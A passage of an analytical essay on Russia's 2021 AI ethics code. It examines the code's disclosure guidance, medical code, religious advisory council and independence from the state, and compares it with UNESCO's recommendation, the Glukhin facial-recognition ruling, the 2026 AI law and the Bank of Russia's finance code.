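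Elsewhere the White Paper weakens the code's recommendation on disclosing the use of AI. It calls for disclosure that is "explicit, clear and obvious", but then suggests putting it in the user agreement or privacy policy, which few people read. It also lists situations in which disclosure may be undesirable, including urgent services such as medical appointments, where drawing attention to the AI might make people distrust a useful service. But health care is surely a critical area of life, so the code's recommendation should apply most clearly there.

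The White Paper describes how students at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked for about five months with a teaching assistant called Jill Watson without suspecting that it was an AI system. It does not judge whether the university acted properly, and its advice could support either view. Under that advice, the system would have had to answer truthfully if a student had asked, but giving it a human name and a teaching role could count as misleading the students.

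The White Paper cites stricter rules abroad. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, providers must tell users when they are talking to a chatbot. The commission evidently knew of this alternative and chose to leave more to the developer's judgement.

### The medical code

The most ambitious document from the commission's work is a separate code of ethics for AI in medicine and health care. The alliance presented it in April 2025, about two years after a meeting of ethics officers and signatories decided to take up the subject.

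The commission's working group on medicine is responsible for ethical standards in that field. Its head, Andrey Vorobyov, runs a medical company, and at least nine of the fourteen people listed on the website work for companies, including several that develop medical AI. The group therefore has plenty of technical knowledge, but the list includes no one from a patients' organisation.

Russia also already has binding rules for AI in medicine. Developers must register AI software that qualifies as a medical device, and Neznamov and colleagues count 12 national standards for AI in clinical medicine. An ethics code is more useful for questions that registration does not settle. The White Paper's chapter on medicine includes several, such as whether an AI system should give a patient bad news and whether patients should consent separately to the use of AI in their treatment.

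### The advisory council

After September 2025 the commission also gained an advisory council that includes representatives of what Russia calls its traditional religions. According to AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council*, the council's purpose is to ensure harmony between progress and "the spiritual foundations of society". The public can send it questions about the moral side of technology.

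Of the council's 30 members, 22 are on the website's list of commission members and one is the commission's executive secretary. The other seven are the religious representatives. Five have ties to the Russian Orthodox Church, one is a mufti, and one is a rabbi. None of the seven is Buddhist, although Russia usually counts Buddhism among its traditional religions.

The religious members can bring a different perspective, but the commission's members outnumber them by about three to one. Under the 2022 regulation, the supervisory council was already meant to involve religious representatives, and it is unclear how the two councils relate. The home page of the code's website names the members of the commission and its working groups, but not those of the supervisory council.

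## Is the code independent of the state?

Government bodies helped write the code, so its origin is not independent of the state. The code could also be state-aligned in its content, if its guidelines for companies include pursuing the state's goals, or in its effect, if it changes what companies and officials do in ways that suit the state. These do not always go together, since a ministry could draft a code that protects people well, and companies could write one without official help that causes the government no difficulty.

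Most of the code, including principles such as avoiding harm and keeping people responsible, would suit almost any country. The main exceptions are the domestic version's two mentions of national priorities and the clause on state control of "strong" AI. Under clause 1.1 of AI Alliance's *Code of Ethics* (2021), AI actors should also take account of moral, spiritual and cultural values and of national traditions. Clause 2.1 calls for forecasts of how major decisions about AI might change society's "value and cultural paradigm". This wording is vague, and nobody seems to check whether signatories act on it.

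The code's effect is harder to judge because the commission has published no assessment of any signatory. Chernyshenko was still promoting the code in September 2026, and the Foreign Ministry has hosted a meeting of a Committee on AI Ethics, according to AI Alliance Russia. These activities show official approval, but not that the code has changed how anyone builds AI.

### Published criticism

Direct criticism of the code is scarce. Savvina objected that it covers only civilian AI and doubted that people obey rules without sanctions, but neither point concerns the code's links to the government. Petrella and colleagues argued that state-owned firms lead Russian AI policy, which is only indirectly relevant to the code.

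Journalists and human-rights groups have paid more attention to what the state does with AI. *Russia China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence for Dictators* (2024), an opinion article in The Moscow Times, criticised Russian AI policy as a whole and quoted Putin's complaint that Western language models reflect ethics and norms "to which we object". *Moscow's Use of Facial Recognition Technology Challenged* (2020), by Anastasiia Zlobina of Human Rights Watch, appeared more than a year before the code existed and reported on a complaint by the activist Alyona Popova and the politician Vladimir Milov about facial recognition at protests.

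Russian lawyers have argued mostly about legislation. Yulia Kharitonova of Moscow State University, in *Принципы разработки технологий искусственного интеллекта*, considers it premature to write AI principles into law while the technology is growing so fast. Her view, if anything, supports a voluntary code.

No critic seems to have published a full argument that the code serves the state, so such an argument has to rely on the code's text and the commission's regulation. These documents establish the argument's four premises, but its conclusion is an inference.

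### Four premises and the replies to them

The state helped write the code. Defenders can reply that nobody has to join and that the signatories' ethics officers elect members of the commission. Global Digital Forum lists the code's voluntary nature among the reasons it spread.

Both points are true, but they concern who accepts and runs the code, not who wrote it. Elections also make the commission answerable to the code's signatories, and the state controls some of the largest, including Sber. A better reply is that official involvement in such documents is normal. The European Commission appointed the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 guidelines, and few people would dismiss the guidelines for that reason alone.

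Joining may also bring state support, which gives companies a reason to sign that is unrelated to ethics. The defence against this objection is fairly strong, because the clause allows officials to take a signature into account but does not oblige them to, and no ministry seems to have published a funding scheme that favours signatories. If the scoring rules of a grant competition gave points for joining, the code would be working as a tool of industrial policy.

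The most damaging point against the code's independence is that the commission cannot examine state bodies. A private association has no authority over the police or the courts, and other institutions exist to supervise them, which could justify denying the commission any power to punish officials. But publishing an opinion requires no special authority, so this does not explain why the commission may not even consider how the code applies to officials' work. RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* described the code as a document for everyone in the AI market, "including government", so the exclusion prevents the commission from scrutinizing a group that the code was supposed to cover.

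Finally, the code's only penalty is removal from the register. This is a weakness but poor evidence of state control, since a government that wanted to use the code to control companies would probably have given it stronger penalties. A more plausible criticism is that the weak code let both companies and officials put off binding rules.

Defenders of soft rules usually argue that they can be adopted faster than laws. Valentin Malykh, who heads language-model development at an MTS subsidiary, said that new leading models now appear every week, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Закон для нейросети* (2026). The average bill took about half a year to pass the last State Duma, the lower house of parliament.

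But this argument applies better to technical requirements than to principles. New models don't make it less important to avoid discrimination or to let a person review a decision. In the same newspaper article, Sergey Karpovich of the IT company T1 suggested a compromise in which a law would set principles and assign responsibility, while the technical details would go into secondary rules that officials can update more easily.

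### Closeness to UNESCO's recommendation

Defenders can also point to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which member states adopted in November 2021, about four weeks after the code opened for signature. Both documents put human rights first, keep responsibility with people, and call for risk assessment, transparency and protection of personal data. Neither carries penalties. These similarities make it hard to argue that the code's main principles are peculiarly Russian, or that the code is suspicious just because it is voluntary.

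The code compares less well with UNESCO's recommendation on state power. UNESCO addresses its recommendation mainly to governments and asks them to assess how AI systems, including those that public authorities use, affect people's rights. It also says that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people's general behaviour and treating them accordingly). The Russian code has no such rule. Its general language on human rights might cover some of the same conduct, but a signatory that sold surveillance software could more easily argue that it had complied.

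### Facial recognition and *Glukhin v. Russia*

Police use of facial recognition against protesters is a good test of these limits. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of another activist. The police identified him with facial-recognition technology and later used it to locate him, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *Use of facial-recognition technology breached rights of Moscow underground protestor* (2023). A Russian court then convicted him of an administrative offence for not notifying the authorities of his demonstration.

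On 4 July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. He had difficulty proving that the police had used facial recognition. But the Court saw no other explanation for how quickly they had identified him, and the Russian government did not deny using it (*Groundbreaking ruling on facial recognition*, 2023).

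In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights called for detailed rules on when and how authorities may use facial recognition, with strong safeguards against abuse. It saw an even greater need for safeguards when the system scans people live. The judgment did not ban the technology, and Cocito's *Glukhin v. Russia* (2024) emphasises that the Court considered it highly intrusive but not incompatible with fundamental rights in every case.

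The arrest took place before the code existed. If the police did the same thing today, the commission could not consider their conduct, because state bodies are outside its remit. If the software's supplier had signed the code, the commission might learn from the supplier how accurate the system was, but it could not assess whether the police should have searched for a peaceful protester.

The text of the code would not help Glukhin much either. Clause 1.1 treats human rights as the highest value, so he could argue that a supplier should not assist in such a search. The supplier could answer that it had obeyed Russian law, as clause 1.3 requires. But the Court was concerned partly because Russian law did not limit the technology clearly enough. The rule on human responsibility would not stop the arrest, since police officers could make the final decision themselves. The firm rule against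 discrimination also fits the case poorly, because the police would be looking for one man rather than sorting people into groups.

The commission could at most publish general advice on surveillance. A protester arrested this way today could not take the case to the European Court of Human Rights, because Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

### The 2026 AI law

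Early plans for Russia's AI law seemed likely to fill part of this gap. In February 2026 the office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said restrictions would focus on sensitive fields, including courts and public safety, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026). The commercial sector would face no new requirements for the time being.

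The draft that followed on 18 March was broader than this. The law firm BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) describes a right to an explanation and to human review when an AI system makes an autonomous decision affecting someone's rights. People could also challenge decisions that state bodies made with AI. The draft generally exempted defence and state security, so it might still not have covered a case like Glukhin's.

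The Duma did not adopt these plans in full. The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation criticised the original draft, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Duma passed a much narrower text on 8 July. The upper house approved it on 17 July, and Putin signed it on 26 July.

The draft law covered the whole AI market. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), the adopted law concentrates on large foundation models, and legislators removed the detailed division of liability. The law applies to models that can perform many different tasks, serve as a basis for other software and have at least one billion parameters, the internal values a system learns in training. Thotahewage and Tarasenko's *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*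 (2026) gives Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT as Russian examples.

#### Sovereign and national models

The law creates two categories of model. A *sovereign* model is one that a Russian company develops at every stage and can reproduce in full, including the training. A *national* model may use foreign components under an open licence, but a Russian company must determine its essential characteristics. In both cases, the developer must be under Russian control and must store data and process users' requests in Russian-owned data centres in Russia.

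Both types must also comply with Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A 2022 presidential decree lists such values, including human rights, patriotism, service to the fatherland, strong families and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The AI law leaves the government to decide how to test a model against these values.

Checking whether a model conforms to moral values could be difficult. A user called praseodim pointed out in *Госдума России приняла закон* (2026), on the forum Linux.org.ru, that the authorities would be checking a set of numbers. In practice they would presumably test the model's answers, but those can change with the wording of a question, so a model might pass an official test and still give answers that officials dislike.

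The test is not compulsory for every model, and the law does not ban foreign ones. But developers of models in the two categories can receive state support. They can also train on copyrighted works without the owners' consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is publicly accessible without technical restrictions. The government may also require particular sectors to use only sovereign or national models. If it does, a sector can keep using other models until September 2032 if it is already using them on 1 March 2027 and their data is processed and stored in Russia.

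The law therefore ties state support to state-approved values much more directly than the code does. The code's support clause mentions no specific benefit, and the code refers to spiritual values without providing an official test for them. The law now gives the government a better way than the code to influence the answers Russian language models give their users.

In October 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development said it was preparing six resolutions to implement the law. Matveeva, the presidential official who had promoted the code at its signing, said rules on cultural and spiritual values were among those still in development, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях* (2026). The law has no specific penalties yet, as SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes.

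### What the law leaves to the code

The summaries by SL Legal, Pepeliaev Group, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko do not mention an ethics code. The summary line of Izvestia's *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий* (2026) refers to "norms of ethics", which may simply mean the test of traditional values. The official text may still mention ethics codes in passing, but there is no sign that the law gives the 2021 code or its commission a formal role.

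The code applies only where the law does not, but the 2026 law replaces little of it. Many credit-scoring and face-recognition models have far fewer than a billion parameters, so the law does not cover them. Even for large models, the law mainly concerns security, technical documentation, copyright and labels for AI-generated content, so the code still adds to it on discrimination, risk assessment and human supervision. The law gives people the right to label audio and video they make with AI but does not require it, so the commission's stricter advice on labelling digital imitations still serves a purpose.

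The March draft would have left the code much less to cover. It required owners of AI services to tell users when they were dealing with AI, except in obvious cases, and this duty would have largely replaced the code's recommendation on disclosure. Parliament kept the code relevant by cutting such duties. There is no evidence that the code caused the cuts, although its existence may have made voluntary rules look like an adequate substitute.

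Other laws already regulate some of what the code covers. BGP Litigation explains that the personal data law generally bars organisations from making decisions with legal consequences by automated processing alone unless the person agrees in writing. This rule is stricter than the code's advice to let people cancel such decisions "where reasonably applicable".

Further legislation could reduce the code's role again. An expert draft published in October 2026 proposes a right to refuse AI in certain cases and human review of significant decisions. Talia Khabrieva, who directs a government institute for legislation, has proposed similar rules for public administration. According to NIA Federatsiya's *Этико-правовые рамки для искусственного интеллекта* (2026), officials would still make decisions that require discretion, a state body would be presumed responsible for automated decisions within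 its remit, and citizens could demand that a person consider their case. These rules would cover the state bodies that the commission cannot examine, but in October they were only proposals.

### The Bank of Russia's code

The state has its own AI ethics code for finance, an advisory one from the Bank of Russia. Its five principles are human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management.

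| | The 2021 code | The 2026 AI law | The Bank of Russia's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced it | AI Alliance with government bodies | Parliament | The central bank |
| What it covers | Civilian AI, where the law sets no rules | Large foundation models | AI in finance |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, but without specific penalties so far | Advisory |
| Refusing to deal with AI | Recommends letting users end some interactions | No general right in the lawyers' summaries | Recommends that customers have this option |

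On 21 August 2026, NewsProm's *Банки присоединяются к Кодексу нейросетевой этики ЦБ* reported that large banks were signing a memorandum to join the central bank's code. It named only VTB, which is state-controlled. By joining, VTB also agreed to share its experience of AI and help develop industry standards. Sergey Bezbogov, a senior technology manager at VTB, said clearer rules would increase customers' trust and let the bank expand its use of AI more confidently.

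The Bank of Russia's code is less independent of the state than the 2021 code, but it would do more for the 68-year-old loan applicant. Banks may also take its advice more seriously, because the central bank supervises them and can revoke their licences. Neither code would let the applicant force her bank to comply.
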